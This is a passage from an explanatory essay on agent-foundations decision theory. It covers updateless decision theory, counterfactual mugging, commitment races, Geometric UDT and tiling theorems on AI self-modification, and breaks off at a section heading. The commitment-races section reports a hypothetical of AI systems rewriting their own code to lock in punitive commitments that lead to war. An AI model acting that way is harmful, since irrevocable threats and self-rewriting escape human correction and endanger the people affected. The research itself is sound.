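The guarantee also covers options whose payoffs only look random. Suppose one option pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi and the other pays a known amount xₜ. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, it learns to choose the digit when xₜ is below 0.5 and the known amount when xₜ is above 0.5. Under Bayesian decision theory, it would be required to calculate the digit.

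In another case, one option gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's program chooses the other option, which gives 0.5. An agent that knew the value of both options in advance would contradict itself, because it would always choose the option it had predicted it wouldn't. A BRIA learns to choose the option that gives 0.5.

Learning theorists often require instead that an agent's regret shrink to zero, where regret is the gap between what it earned and what another choice would have earned in the same rounds. In the last example, only an agent that randomizes in a way its environment cannot predict can achieve this. Oesterheld and colleagues object to making randomness a requirement of rationality, and they show that low regret can be a bad goal. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets 0.75 but would have got 1 by taking both. An agent that always takes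 two boxes gets 0.25 and would have got no more by taking one. The two-boxing agent therefore has no regret but earns only a third as much, whereas BRIAs learn to take one box.

### What the theory leaves open

Like those of logical induction, these guarantees hold only in the limit, and they don't account for how a choice affects later rounds. The coverage condition can also be dangerous. If "keep the gates shut" were among A's options in a flood, the condition would require A to keep testing it as long as a hypothesis predicted a high reward for it. A would have to use its safety proofs to remove such options before the auction began.

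A BRIA also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise a hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend a different option from the one the agent chooses and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. The factor by which the agent's computing time exceeds that of the hypotheses can grow as slowly as one likes. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later paper, uses BRIAs to relax an assumption in a theorem about tiling.

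The theory's guarantees are much weaker for games between BRIAs. Suppose two of them play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every BRIA gets at least its guaranteed amount in the long run. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, some pair of BRIAs will settle arbitrarily close to it.

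Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate, even though each aims only at its reward in the current round. But another pair could settle near a pattern in which both cooperate in half the rounds and only the second player defects in the rest, which gives the first player an average reward of 0.3 and the second 0.8. In the proof, each agent tests tempting hypotheses only in rounds when the other player's response is the worst one for that agent, so the reward always falls short of what the hypothesis predicted. The two conditions allow this, and they don't determine which outcome a given pair will reach.

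## When in its thinking an agent should commit

An agent that uses everything it knows for each choice can end up worse off than one that fixed its policy earlier, when it knew less. This can happen when someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent would do. Demski responded to such cases by suggesting that an early stage of thinking choose which policies to explore, but left open how early that stage should be.

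### Counterfactual mugging

In 2009 Vladimir Nesov posed a problem called counterfactual mugging. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows these rules.

Suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying loses $10, so causal decision theory recommends refusing. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, also recommends refusing, because the agent already knows it won't get the $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying on heads is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Both theories would then recommend a binding promise to pay, if the agent could make one. Nuclear deterrence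 is similar. A threat to retaliate may prevent an attack, but after an attack, retaliating leaves the defender worse off and is too late to prevent anything.

A careful agent might foresee that it will refuse to pay, and so never plan to. It carries out every plan it makes, but it earns nothing from Omega. If it could rewrite itself before the toss, it would become an agent that pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, needs no promise. It recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before making any observation. Dai's original version, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. On seeing o, the agent takes

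> the available action a with the highest E(u | my policy's response to o is a).

Here u is utility, and E is the expected value under the prior, the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything. The agent uses its observation to identify which response it is choosing, but not to update the probabilities. When Omega asks for $10, the expected values are $45 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

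UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. To evaluate one press, the agent needs a probability q that it presses green the other time. Green is worth 10q dollars and red 5(1 − q), so red looks better if q is below 1/3. The same reasoning applies to the other press, so the agent may press red both times, which would make its low estimate of q accurate.

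Dai corrected this in 2010 with UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. The agent follows

> the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).

The four policies for the buttons are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, so the agent presses green twice. But the number of policies grows very fast. If the reservoir program A had three gates to choose from for each of 100 forecasts, UDT 1.0 would compare three actions each time a forecast arrived, while UDT 1.1 would have to compare 3¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

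*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that, besides choosing a policy, the agent must also stop conditioning on its observations. If it has seen heads and compares policies using its updated probabilities, "pay on heads" is certain to lose $10, so it still refuses to pay.

### When an updateless agent acts as if it had updated

UDT can learn from evidence, because when the prior favours a policy that responds to evidence, UDT chooses that policy. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Omega picks the coin's bias uniformly at random and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Let h be the probability of heads on the final toss, given the practice tosses.

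In Version A, if the final toss is tails, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice tosses. Paying then costs 10h dollars on average and brings in 100(1 − h), so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. If all k practice tosses were heads, h is (k + 1)/(k + 2), so the agent pays when k is 8, is indifferent when k is 9, and refuses when k is 10. It behaves as if it had updated on the practice tosses and then committed.

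In Version B, Omega considers every sequence of practice tosses that the agent might have seen. If the final toss is tails, Omega gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of paying across all those sequences. With ten practice tosses, the prior chance that all are heads is 1/11, so a policy of paying in that case raises the chance of getting the $100 on tails by 1/11. Tails comes up half the time overall, so this adds about $4.55 in expected value. The expected cost is $10 × 1/11 × 11/12, or about 83 cents. The agent should therefore pay even after ten heads, and a similar calculation shows that it should pay after any other sequence.

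Demski and colleagues call the practice tosses irrelevant in Version B. That is true at these prices, but if Omega asked for $60, the agent should refuse whenever h was above 5/6.

In general, UDT gives the same answer as ordinary updating when a choice in one branch doesn't affect the value or the probability of any other. A policy's expected utility is a sum over possible observations, each weighted by its probability, and in this case the choice leaves the rest of the sum constant. When A sets the gates for a forecast of heavy rain, nothing that would happen under a forecast of drizzle depends on its choice, so it can update as usual.

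### When the coin is a digit of pi

Omega could use the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, asking for $10 if the digit is odd and, if it is even, rewarding agents that would have paid. An agent that has not calculated the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so a commitment to pay is again worth $45. Once the agent finds that the digit is odd, it would save $10 by refusing.

UDT's answer now depends on the prior. A logically omniscient prior gives the true parity a probability of 1 from the start, so a UDT agent with that prior refuses to pay. To pay, the agent must use the probabilities from an earlier stage of its thinking. It must make a logical precommitment, which means choosing a policy at that stage and keeping to it after working out the digit.

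*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tries to keep part of the agent permanently ignorant, with a version of the logical inductor that starts with no information about which mathematical theory it is in. The attempt fails because a short program can generate the digits of pi. A string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe, so a powerful inductor assigns a higher probability to the true digits. According to *Doubts about Updatelessness*, this case raised doubts about whether an agent can be updateless in full generality.

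### An agent that can simulate its predictor

The timing matters even when nobody asks the agent to pay, as in a version of Newcomb's problem. As before, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the open one. This predictor reasons well but has less computing time than the agent, so the agent can simulate it and find out whether it filled the closed box.

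Suppose the agent does this before choosing. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes adds $1,000, so the agent takes both. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's calculations, but it can work out that the agent will reason like this, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

If the agent instead decides early to take only the closed box, whatever it calculates later, the predictor can follow its thinking up to that point. The predictor then fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000. Extra thinking before the decision would have lost the agent $999,000, even if it used no time or resources. The usual measure of the value of computation leaves out this loss because it doesn't include how a disposition to keep thinking affects others' predictions.

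The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in $1,000,000 whenever it is at least 95 per cent sure that the agent will take only that box, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5 per cent of the time and average almost $1,000,050. But if the predictor puts in $10,000 for each percentage point of confidence, each 1 per cent chance of taking both boxes gains the agent $10 and loses it $10,000, so the agent should never take both.

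Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turns early commitment into an algorithm. To make a decision with the prices of a logical inductor on day n, the agent goes back to the prices of a much earlier day f(n), such as log n. It then does the following:

1. It considers a list of policies, each of which is a program that takes the day-n prices as input and outputs an action.
2. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the day-f(n) prices, except that it occasionally explores by picking one at random.
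3. It runs that policy on the day-n prices and takes the resulting action.

The decision still depends mostly on the later beliefs, but the earlier ones determine how the agent uses them. Day f(n) may be too early for the market to price sentences about this particular decision. Each policy is therefore valued for a typical decision that refers back to the same early day, and the policy itself accounts for the details. The list of policies must also grow slowly, or the policy that looks best will often be one whose value the market has badly overestimated.

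As n grows, the agent learns to pay in the pi version of counterfactual mugging if the digit is too hard to calculate by day f(n). In Newcomb's problem, it takes only the closed box if the predictor can follow its thinking past that day. It also learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. It still fails Troll Bridge, because a slowly growing f only delays when the inductor finds the argument against crossing.

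### Too early and too late

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it solves these problems only if somebody chooses f well, and it does not explain how to do that. Suppose the predictor can follow the first 1,000 steps of the agent's thinking. If the agent's beliefs about policies become sensible after 500 steps, it can commit at any stage between 500 and 1,000. But if they become sensible only after 2,000, the agent must either choose a policy using nearly worthless beliefs or commit after the last step the predictor can follow.

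A logical inductor makes this worse because it guarantees nothing about the quality of its prices on any particular day. A slower f lets the agent commit before it can calculate easier digits, but the agent then takes longer to learn which policies are good.

Sometimes no stage of an agent's thinking is early enough for it to commit. Demski imagines an agent whose creator ran it only after checking that it would plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it would prefer planting to never having existed. At an early stage where it didn't know whether it existed, it would choose to plant. If its first data include evidence that it exists, it knows at every stage that the creator ran it, and planting seems to have only a downside.

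Early in its thinking, an agent could pick the policy "think longer, then choose a policy". UDT 2, an informal successor to UDT 1.1, uses this method to decide how long to think. But Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) points out that this works only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognise how unreliable they are.

Richard Ngo asked whether an earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied beneath Demski's post that he and Demski had tried this. Each extra stage protects more against learning too much, but it also gives more power to a stage that knows very little. Soto thinks no general solution exists, because "too early" means that the agent has updated on too little information and "too late" means that it has updated on too much. To choose the right stage, one would already have to know which information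 the agent should update on.

### Commitment races

The difficulty grows when several agents are each trying to commit before the others. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose your payoffs are as follows, and the other driver's are the same with the roles reversed:

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
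|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 2 | 1 |
| You go straight | 3 | −10 |

In the game of Chicken, if the other driver sees you throw your steering wheel out of the window, their best response is to swerve, which gives you the outcome you prefer. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will be bullies, who make threats they expect to work, and also cowards, who usually give in to credible threats. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do.

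"Before" refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, not to clock time. If you work out that the other driver has committed, you will swerve, so you may prefer to commit before thinking about what the other driver will do. Suppose you expect that if you wait, the other driver will commit and you will get 1. If you commit now and the other driver does the same with probability p, your expected payoff is 3(1 − p) − 10p. Committing looks better if p is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent. If both drivers start with an estimate below that, both commit and get −10.

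Kokotajlo also imagines two AI systems that think a little about game theory and then each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as an unfair demand, so when they meet many years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their earlier commitments force them into a war. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could make such commitments more easily than people can, by changing their own code. He had once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to commit to anything. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

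UDT makes an agent want to move first in every game, or at least to have the option. Demski describes two such agents as racing "to make the most uninformed decision". Each wants to choose a whole policy with less thought, even though choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action. A single agent can coordinate with itself by returning to its own prior, but two agents have no reason to expect their priors to match.

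### Does updatelessness solve the problem?

In 2024 Soto argued that being updateless is unlikely to keep very capable agents out of commitment races, although some people expect it to, because UDT only maximises expected value according to the prior. If the prior gives a high enough probability to other agents backing down, a UDT agent will act aggressively early on. Nor can the agent avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent has in effect committed without using that information.

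Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the hard part is choosing that response. In a game of Chicken, a driver who lets their action depend on what the other driver does can avoid a crash, but can also be exploited. Agents with different priors will make this tradeoff differently.

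A more constructive reply is to remove the incentive to bully. In the game above, both drivers get 2 if they both swerve. If the other driver has committed to going straight, you could go straight too with probability r. The bully then expects 3(1 − r) − 10r, which is less than 2 if r is above 1/13. A crash risk of about 8 per cent is therefore enough, as long as the bully can predict your response. Both drivers must also regard the same outcome as fair, even if they mean to punish only bullies, as Kokotajlo's two AI systems did.

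Another suggestion is that an agent should ignore its observations when choosing a policy but always update on the results of calculations. Nobody would then have a reason to avoid thinking. The agent would give up the gains from the pi version of counterfactual mugging, though such cases may be rare in practice. Other agents might not accept the same rule, however, and one that didn't could still try to commit first.

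*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent can resist others' influence by not simulating them until it has committed. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the proposed solution might work, but now because it could stop a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

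Soto seems right that no rule can work for every prior. The reason, given in a comment on Demski's 2019 post, is that the best strategy in games like Chicken depends on which outcome the other player is aiming for, so no strategy is best against everyone. But this does not show that real agents will end up in disastrous races. Soto accepts that agents with suitable priors could cooperate, and that people may be able to identify some kinds of information that are safe to learn.

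### Commitments that can change

If an agent can neither trust its earliest beliefs nor discard them, it might let its commitments develop as it thinks. Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) explains why this is hard. An agent that is uncertain only about a coin flip can write down a simple policy that its later selves follow without thinking. When the uncertainty is about logic, the early self must hand control to later selves that know more than it does and whose reasoning it doesn't understand. It has the same problem with them that A has with B.

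Garrabrant concludes that a stable agent needs a single centre of control, simple enough for the agent's early stages to follow, which the powerful later stages continue to serve. This describes what a solution would look like but doesn't provide one. A centre that simple may also lack the knowledge to give good instructions.

In 2023 Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author known as SMK proposed open-minded updatelessness. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes it as letting an agent make some changes to its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. In the original proposal, the agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered or when it reflects on how to choose a prior, but not just because it has seen how a coin landed.

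Demski defended the idea in 2024 with a repeated counterfactual mugging. Every week, Omega asks the agent for $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week the agent would have paid. UDT pays every week forever, since the calculation never changes. Demski finds paying less plausible as the weeks pass, especially if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, because the agent keeps spending money for the benefit of a world that doesn't exist.

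He also imagines a prior that gives a 50 per cent chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward agents for having a policy of updating everywhere else. With this prior, UDT would refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth to please the lizards, even after it was clear they didn't exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will contain many such worlds.

As a remedy, Demski proposes that the agent move gradually to a later prior, so that it eventually takes account of every fact. Dai replied that ordinary Bayesian agents can also have absurd priors, such as a belief in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Another reader pointed out that there may be as many worlds that punish a policy as reward it. Demski accepted that he had overstated how often the problem would arise, but he doubts that the rewards and punishments all cancel out. Soto makes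 the more basic objection that any update gives up some of the benefit of commitment, and that the agent cannot know in advance which updates are safe.

In 2023, Soto and Demski tried to build a logically updateless agent from a logical inductor. Such an agent's policy must specify what to do for every set of beliefs the agent might reach by thinking longer. But a sentence that lists all the probabilities an inductor assigns on a given day is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to by then. The inductor therefore has no probabilities for the events the policy depends on.

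Demski and colleagues describe unpublished work by Eisenstat that extends the inductor's beliefs to these long sentences, so that the agent can treat its later prices as observations. Soto proposed the further condition that an agent confident that every number has some property should be equally confident that any particular number has it, even if the sentence about that number is too long for the agent to have priced. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions like these will make UDT 1.0 workable. They call the version Soto and Demski obtained in 2023 "not a very good one", and it also left open which information the agent should update on.

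### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) treats the agent's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. For example, an AI system thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies.

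On some hypotheses, people care about what happens in other possible worlds as well as their own. Demski calls these hypotheses "nosy neighbours". The table compares four policies by expected utility:

| Policy | If people care only about their own world | If they care equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
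| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, a UDT agent makes what people value. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that people value puppies, because rainbows are easier to make.

Geometric UDT begins with a fallback policy, which is what an agent that updates would do. A hypothesis's gain is how much more expected utility a new policy has than the fallback under that hypothesis. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes the product of the gains without making any of them negative. This rules out always making rainbows, which would lose all the expected utility under the puppy hypothesis.

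The hypotheses can still trade. Suppose each assigns value to what the AI makes in both worlds, and puppies and rainbows are each worth twice as much if the AI makes them in the world where people don't value them, because they are easier to make there. If the AI makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, the rainbow hypothesis gets 200 instead of 100 and the puppy hypothesis gets 180 instead of 90. The product of the gains is 100 × 90 = 9,000.

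The method has trouble when two hypotheses are exact opposites, because whatever one gains the other loses. If no hypothesis may be made worse off, neither can gain, so the product is always zero. The agent then has no reason to prefer a change that helps every other hypothesis. If the list is so broad that every hypothesis has an opposite, any change that helps one hypothesis hurts another. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a coalition that very probably includes human values, but he has not worked out how to choose it.

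One reader objected to the example, arguing that if people really care equally about both worlds, they should want the AI to make rainbows, which give the higher expected value. Demski replies that people want what they truly value, even if they can't yet say what it is, and that Geometric UDT guarantees those values are satisfied at least as well as they would be under the fallback. They disagree about whether to maximise expected value when uncertain about one's own values, and the bargaining method doesn't settle that.

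### Where the prior comes from

A textbook problem supplies the prior, for example by stating that the coin is fair, but a real agent has to get its prior from somewhere else. In February 2026 Demski called this a real drawback of UDT. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's beliefs at the time of the decision, and causal decision theory needs those plus some causal information. UDT also needs to know which earlier beliefs to return to, including which mathematical facts they should contain. For example, when the trillionth digit of pi is odd, the agent refuses to pay if its earlier beliefs include that digit and pays if they don't.

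An agent that comes with a prior, such as Hutter's AIXI, loses little by committing early. A system meant to act on behalf of people loses more, because people can't write down their own prior. Suppose they had narrowed it down to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one would be a disaster. They would want the system to find out which candidate was right and then act on it, so it should update on this question at least.

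Demski suggests that the agent could keep its prior in its current state alongside its updated beliefs, and revise both over time. This would be a form of open-minded updatelessness. The agent would still need a rule for when to revise the prior, which would determine how much of its earlier commitment it keeps.

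## When an expected-utility maximiser leaves itself unmodified

An agent that follows UDT already takes the action it would have wanted to commit to, so it should gain nothing by rewriting itself to enforce the commitment. As far as Demski and colleagues knew in 2025, nobody had published a theorem showing this, and they set out to prove one. Earlier attempts at tiling theorems for expected-utility maximisers used logical inductors and did not address updatelessness.

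### Trusting oneself for a fixed number of steps

Sam Eisenstat proved a theorem about an agent that acts on a logical inductor's estimates. Demski calls it a "limited tiling result" in *Seeking Collaborators*. A formula gives the utility of every infinite sequence of actions, and each day the agent takes action 0 or action 1, whichever has the higher estimated utility. Actions in the distant future must make less and less difference to the utility, so the theorem rescales it each day to keep the stakes from shrinking to zero.

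Instead of choosing for itself, the agent could let another program choose its next k actions, where k is any fixed number. Eisenstat showed that, as the days go by, the gain the agent expects from doing this approaches zero or becomes negative. The argument adds one step at a time:

1. For a single step, the other program can only supply action 0 or action 1, and the agent already takes the one that looks better.
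2. For two steps, the agent considers its position after the other program's first action. By tomorrow's estimates, whatever it chooses tomorrow will look at least as good as the program's second action.
3. A logical inductor's estimates today approach the ones it expects to have tomorrow, so the agent reaches the same conclusion today.
4. Each further step repeats the argument.

Each repetition adds another approximate equality. If each is off by up to 0.001, ten steps can be off by 0.01 and a thousand steps by 1, which is the whole range of the rescaled utility. The errors shrink with time, but if k grew too, there would always be new equalities that were not yet accurate. Similarly, a person may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach a distant island, but stay ashore because they don't quite trust themselves to keep going. With a 99 per cent chance of continuing at each of 200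 stages, they would arrive only about 13 per cent of the time.

The theorem also covers only programs whose actions the agent can work out in advance. It therefore excludes successors like B, which spends an hour on decisions that A must make in a minute.

The formula imposes another restriction because it gives a utility for any sequence of actions, so the agent can always calculate afterwards what a different action would have earned. This helps with the five-and-ten problem and even Troll Bridge, but it makes the agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It also causes trouble if the environment runs a copy of the agent and pays 1 for doing the opposite of what the copy does. The agent always matches its copy and earns 0, but it calculates that the other action would have earned 1 each time. It therefore comes to value each action at ½ while expecting 0 from "whatever I do". Eisenstat's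 theorem has to assume that such gaps don't occur, even after somebody has altered the agent's last k actions.

### Looking one step ahead

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* starts from a different kind of agent. At each step, a program outputs an action and the program that will act next, which may be itself. The agent estimates utility given that it takes an action, so it no longer has to evaluate actions in isolation from what they reveal about it. The proof uses four assumptions:

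- The agent expects the same utility from "I take an action" as from the particular action it will take.
- The environment is fair, in the sense that learning that an expected-utility maximiser chose an action is not bad news about what the action leads to.
- Before the agent would hand over to another program, it can work out what that program would do next and do the same thing itself.
- Given a fact that the agent will have checked by tomorrow, its estimate today equals the estimate it expects to have tomorrow.

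The post illustrates the copying assumption with a fair environment that rewards a "hamster dance". The agent only half remembers the steps, but another program contains them all. If the agent can work out the program's next move, it makes that move and leaves itself unmodified. Otherwise, it does better by turning itself into that program.

Suppose handing over to some other program looked strictly better to today's agent than handing over to an expected-utility maximiser. Tomorrow's maximiser could copy that program's action and its choice of successor, so by tomorrow's estimates the maximiser would do at least as well. By the last assumption, today's agent must agree, which contradicts the supposition. If the agent breaks ties in favour of maximisers, every successor in the chain will be one.

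This proof fails for an agent that explores, because when exploring it does not take the action that looks best. But an agent that never explores may have worthless beliefs about the actions it avoids, which is how it came to take the $5. The proof also needs exact equalities, which a logical inductor satisfies only in the limit. After a reader questioned the post's last assumption, the author became less confident that it holds for all the facts it would need to cover.

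The post goes through nine obstacles to extending Eisenstat's theorem and considers how far the new proof deals with each:

| Obstacle | How the new proof deals with it |
|---|---|
| The agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Estimates utility given that the agent takes the action |
| Any long sequence of actions is very unlikely, so estimates given that sequence are unstable | Looks only one step ahead |
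| Traders can't find the sentences about the agent's own situation | Describes the situation through the chain of successors |
| A later agent may have forgotten what an earlier one knew | Leaves this unsolved |
| The agent must predict a program that reacts to its surroundings | Requires only that the later agent can |
| Some environments punish the agent's way of choosing | Excludes them by assumption |
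| The agent never sees the results of rewrites it doesn't make | Helps partly, by assuming that only actions matter |
| The agent must spell out its own future choices as particular actions | Mostly avoids this |
| Small errors add up over a long chain | Leaves this unsolved, though single steps may help |

### Rewriting as a change of policy

Demski and colleagues describe a self-modifying action as one that also determines how the agent will respond to certain other observations. Every such action has a harmless counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also go through the motions without changing anything.

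Suppose A must decide tonight whether to hold or release some water, and in the morning which of two gates to open. Every combination is safe for the dam. A will have no record in the morning of what it did tonight. The electricity it generates depends on both choices:

| | Gate 1 in the morning | Gate 2 in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Hold tonight | 4 | 8 |
| Release tonight | 5 | 3 |

Tonight A can also rewire itself so that it is bound to open a particular gate in the morning. Take the policy "tonight, hold and lock in gate 2; in the morning, open gate 1". The morning instruction never takes effect because the rewiring overrides it. To find the effective policy, we replace the rewiring with its harmless counterpart and change the morning instruction to the action the rewiring would force, which gives "tonight, hold; in the morning, open gate 2". If a policy contains several rewirings,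 we repeat this until none is left. The definition requires that this process always end with the same result, which rules out conflicting rewirings of the same response and loops in which rewirings keep forcing one another.

The theorem for UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, needs one assumption, called policy fairness. Two policies with the same effective policy must have the same expected utility. An environment may therefore penalise agents for walking east, since any agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for not modifying themselves.

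The theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification:

1. Take any self-modifying policy π, and let eff(π) be its effective policy.
2. eff(π) contains no self-modification, so the effective policy of eff(π) is eff(π) itself.
3. π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. UDT 1.1 compares every policy, including eff(π). So whatever self-modifying policy it considers, it has an option that is just as good and involves no rewriting.

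The proof is correct, but it has little to do with trust. Tonight's A chooses the morning gate as well as tonight's action, so there is no later decision for it to trust. That violates the Vingean principle, which requires A to trust a later agent without knowing what it will do. A capable agent also can't realistically plan its response to every possible observation in one huge calculation.

### Choosing one response at a time

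UDT 1.0 is a better test because it chooses each response separately, so A has to decide tonight while still uncertain which gate it will open in the morning. It can fail to coordinate with itself, as in the example of the red and green buttons, and then it wants to rewrite itself. If A thinks the chance that it will open gate 1 in the morning is above five in six, releasing the water tonight looks better than holding it. If it thinks the chance that it will hold the water tonight is below one in three, gate 1 looks better than gate 2. A could therefore settle on releasing the water and opening gate 1, which is worth 5, when it would get 8 by holding the water and committing in advance to gate 2.

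A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude such traps. Demski and colleagues first do this by assuming policy coordination. This means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the one A follows, then on every observation, that policy's response must look at least as good to A as A's own response. In the trap, holding and opening gate 2 is the better policy, but holding looks worse to A than releasing, so the assumption fails.

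Suppose, for contradiction, that A strictly prefers some rewiring tonight to every ordinary action. By policy fairness, A's effective policy is as good overall as its actual one. By policy coordination, the effective policy's action tonight must then look at least as good as the rewiring. But that action is an ordinary one, which contradicts the supposition.

The theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. A trusts its later choices because the theorem assumes that A never underrates a response, not because of how A makes decisions. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

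Their main theorem replaces it with five narrower ones. In the terms of the example, they are:

- **Limited self-modification.** A rewiring changes A's response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not another rewiring.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Rewiring itself to open a gate has the same expected utility as performing the harmless counterpart and opening that gate anyway.
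- **Faith in joint argmax.** Argmax means the option with the highest value, as opposed to the value itself. Suppose A learns only that in the morning it will open whichever gate belongs to the best combination of choices. With the best action tonight, it must then expect at least as much as that combination is worth.
- **Action coordination.** A is certain that the gate that looks best on its own in the morning is also part of the best combination.
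- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** A is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it need not know what that is.

Suppose A leans towards holding the water strongly enough that gate 2 looks best in the morning. We can follow the proof for one rewiring, "hold tonight and lock in gate 1". In each line of the proof, "best" means best among tonight's ordinary actions.

| Expected utility of ... | Value | Relation to the line above |
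|---|---|---|
| Holding and locking in gate 1 | 4 | |
| Holding, and opening gate 1 in the morning | 4 | Equal, by fine-grained fairness |
| The best action tonight, if A opens gate 1 in the morning | 5 | At least as high, since holding is one option |
| The best combination of an action tonight and a gate in the morning | 8 | At least as high, since gate 1 is one option |
| The best action tonight, if A will open whichever gate belongs to the best combination | 8 | At least as high, by faith in joint argmax |
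| The best action tonight, if A will open whichever gate looks best on its own | 8 | Equal, by action coordination |
| The best action tonight | 8 | Equal, by knowledge of the decision procedure |

The values never fall from one line to the next, so the rewiring is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The same chain works for any rewiring. The most tempting one, holding and locking in gate 2, is worth 8, which only equals what A expects from holding. In general,

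> E(u | I take the self-modifying action m) ≤ the highest E(u | I take a), over all ordinary actions a.

This result does respect the Vingean principle. In the last line, knowing that its own rule will choose the gate is enough for A to leave the choice alone, even if it hasn't worked out which gate it will open.

Demski and colleagues also give an earlier version of the theorem, with the stronger conclusion that a rewiring is no better than its own harmless counterpart. This version requires a stronger form of coordination, in which learning tonight's action never changes which gate is best in the morning. The reservoir example violates this requirement, since gate 2 is best after holding and gate 1 after releasing. Releasing and locking in gate 1 is worth 5, but only releasing is worth 3 because A will then open gate 2, so the stronger conclusion fails too. A still has no reason to rewire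 itself, since holding is worth 8.

### Knowing what a choice is worth before making it

Faith in joint argmax is the most demanding of the five assumptions. Suppose A has calculated that holding and opening gate 2 is worth 8, but has not yet worked out that its own rule will choose gate 2 in the morning. It gives each gate a probability of 1/2 of being chosen, so it expects (4 + 8)/2 = 6 from holding and then opening whichever gate its rule picks. It expects 8 from holding and locking in gate 2, so it rewires itself.

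A's rule is fine in this case, since it would have chosen gate 2 anyway, but A lacks a calculation about itself. The theorem requires A to value the unknown result of its rule as highly as it would if it had already done that calculation. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. A logically omniscient agent would have no difficulty, but it would also know which gate it was going to open.

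The assumption also allows A to overestimate its own choices. If A expected 100 from whichever gate its rule picked, it would satisfy the assumption and turn down every rewiring, including good ones. An overconfident agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions for leaving itself unmodified. Whether A is right to trust itself depends on how accurate its expectations are.

The fifth line of the proof also raises a difficulty, because it contains one expected value inside another. A is estimating the result of a rule that uses A's own estimates, and ordinary probability theory doesn't specify how a distribution should assign probabilities to statements about itself. Christiano and colleagues' reflection principle provides a consistent way to do this, but no computer can calculate the distribution they describe. Demski and colleagues expect that rebuilding the theorem on that basis would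 improve it but leave it somewhat unrealistic.

### When a rewrite is not equivalent to the later choice

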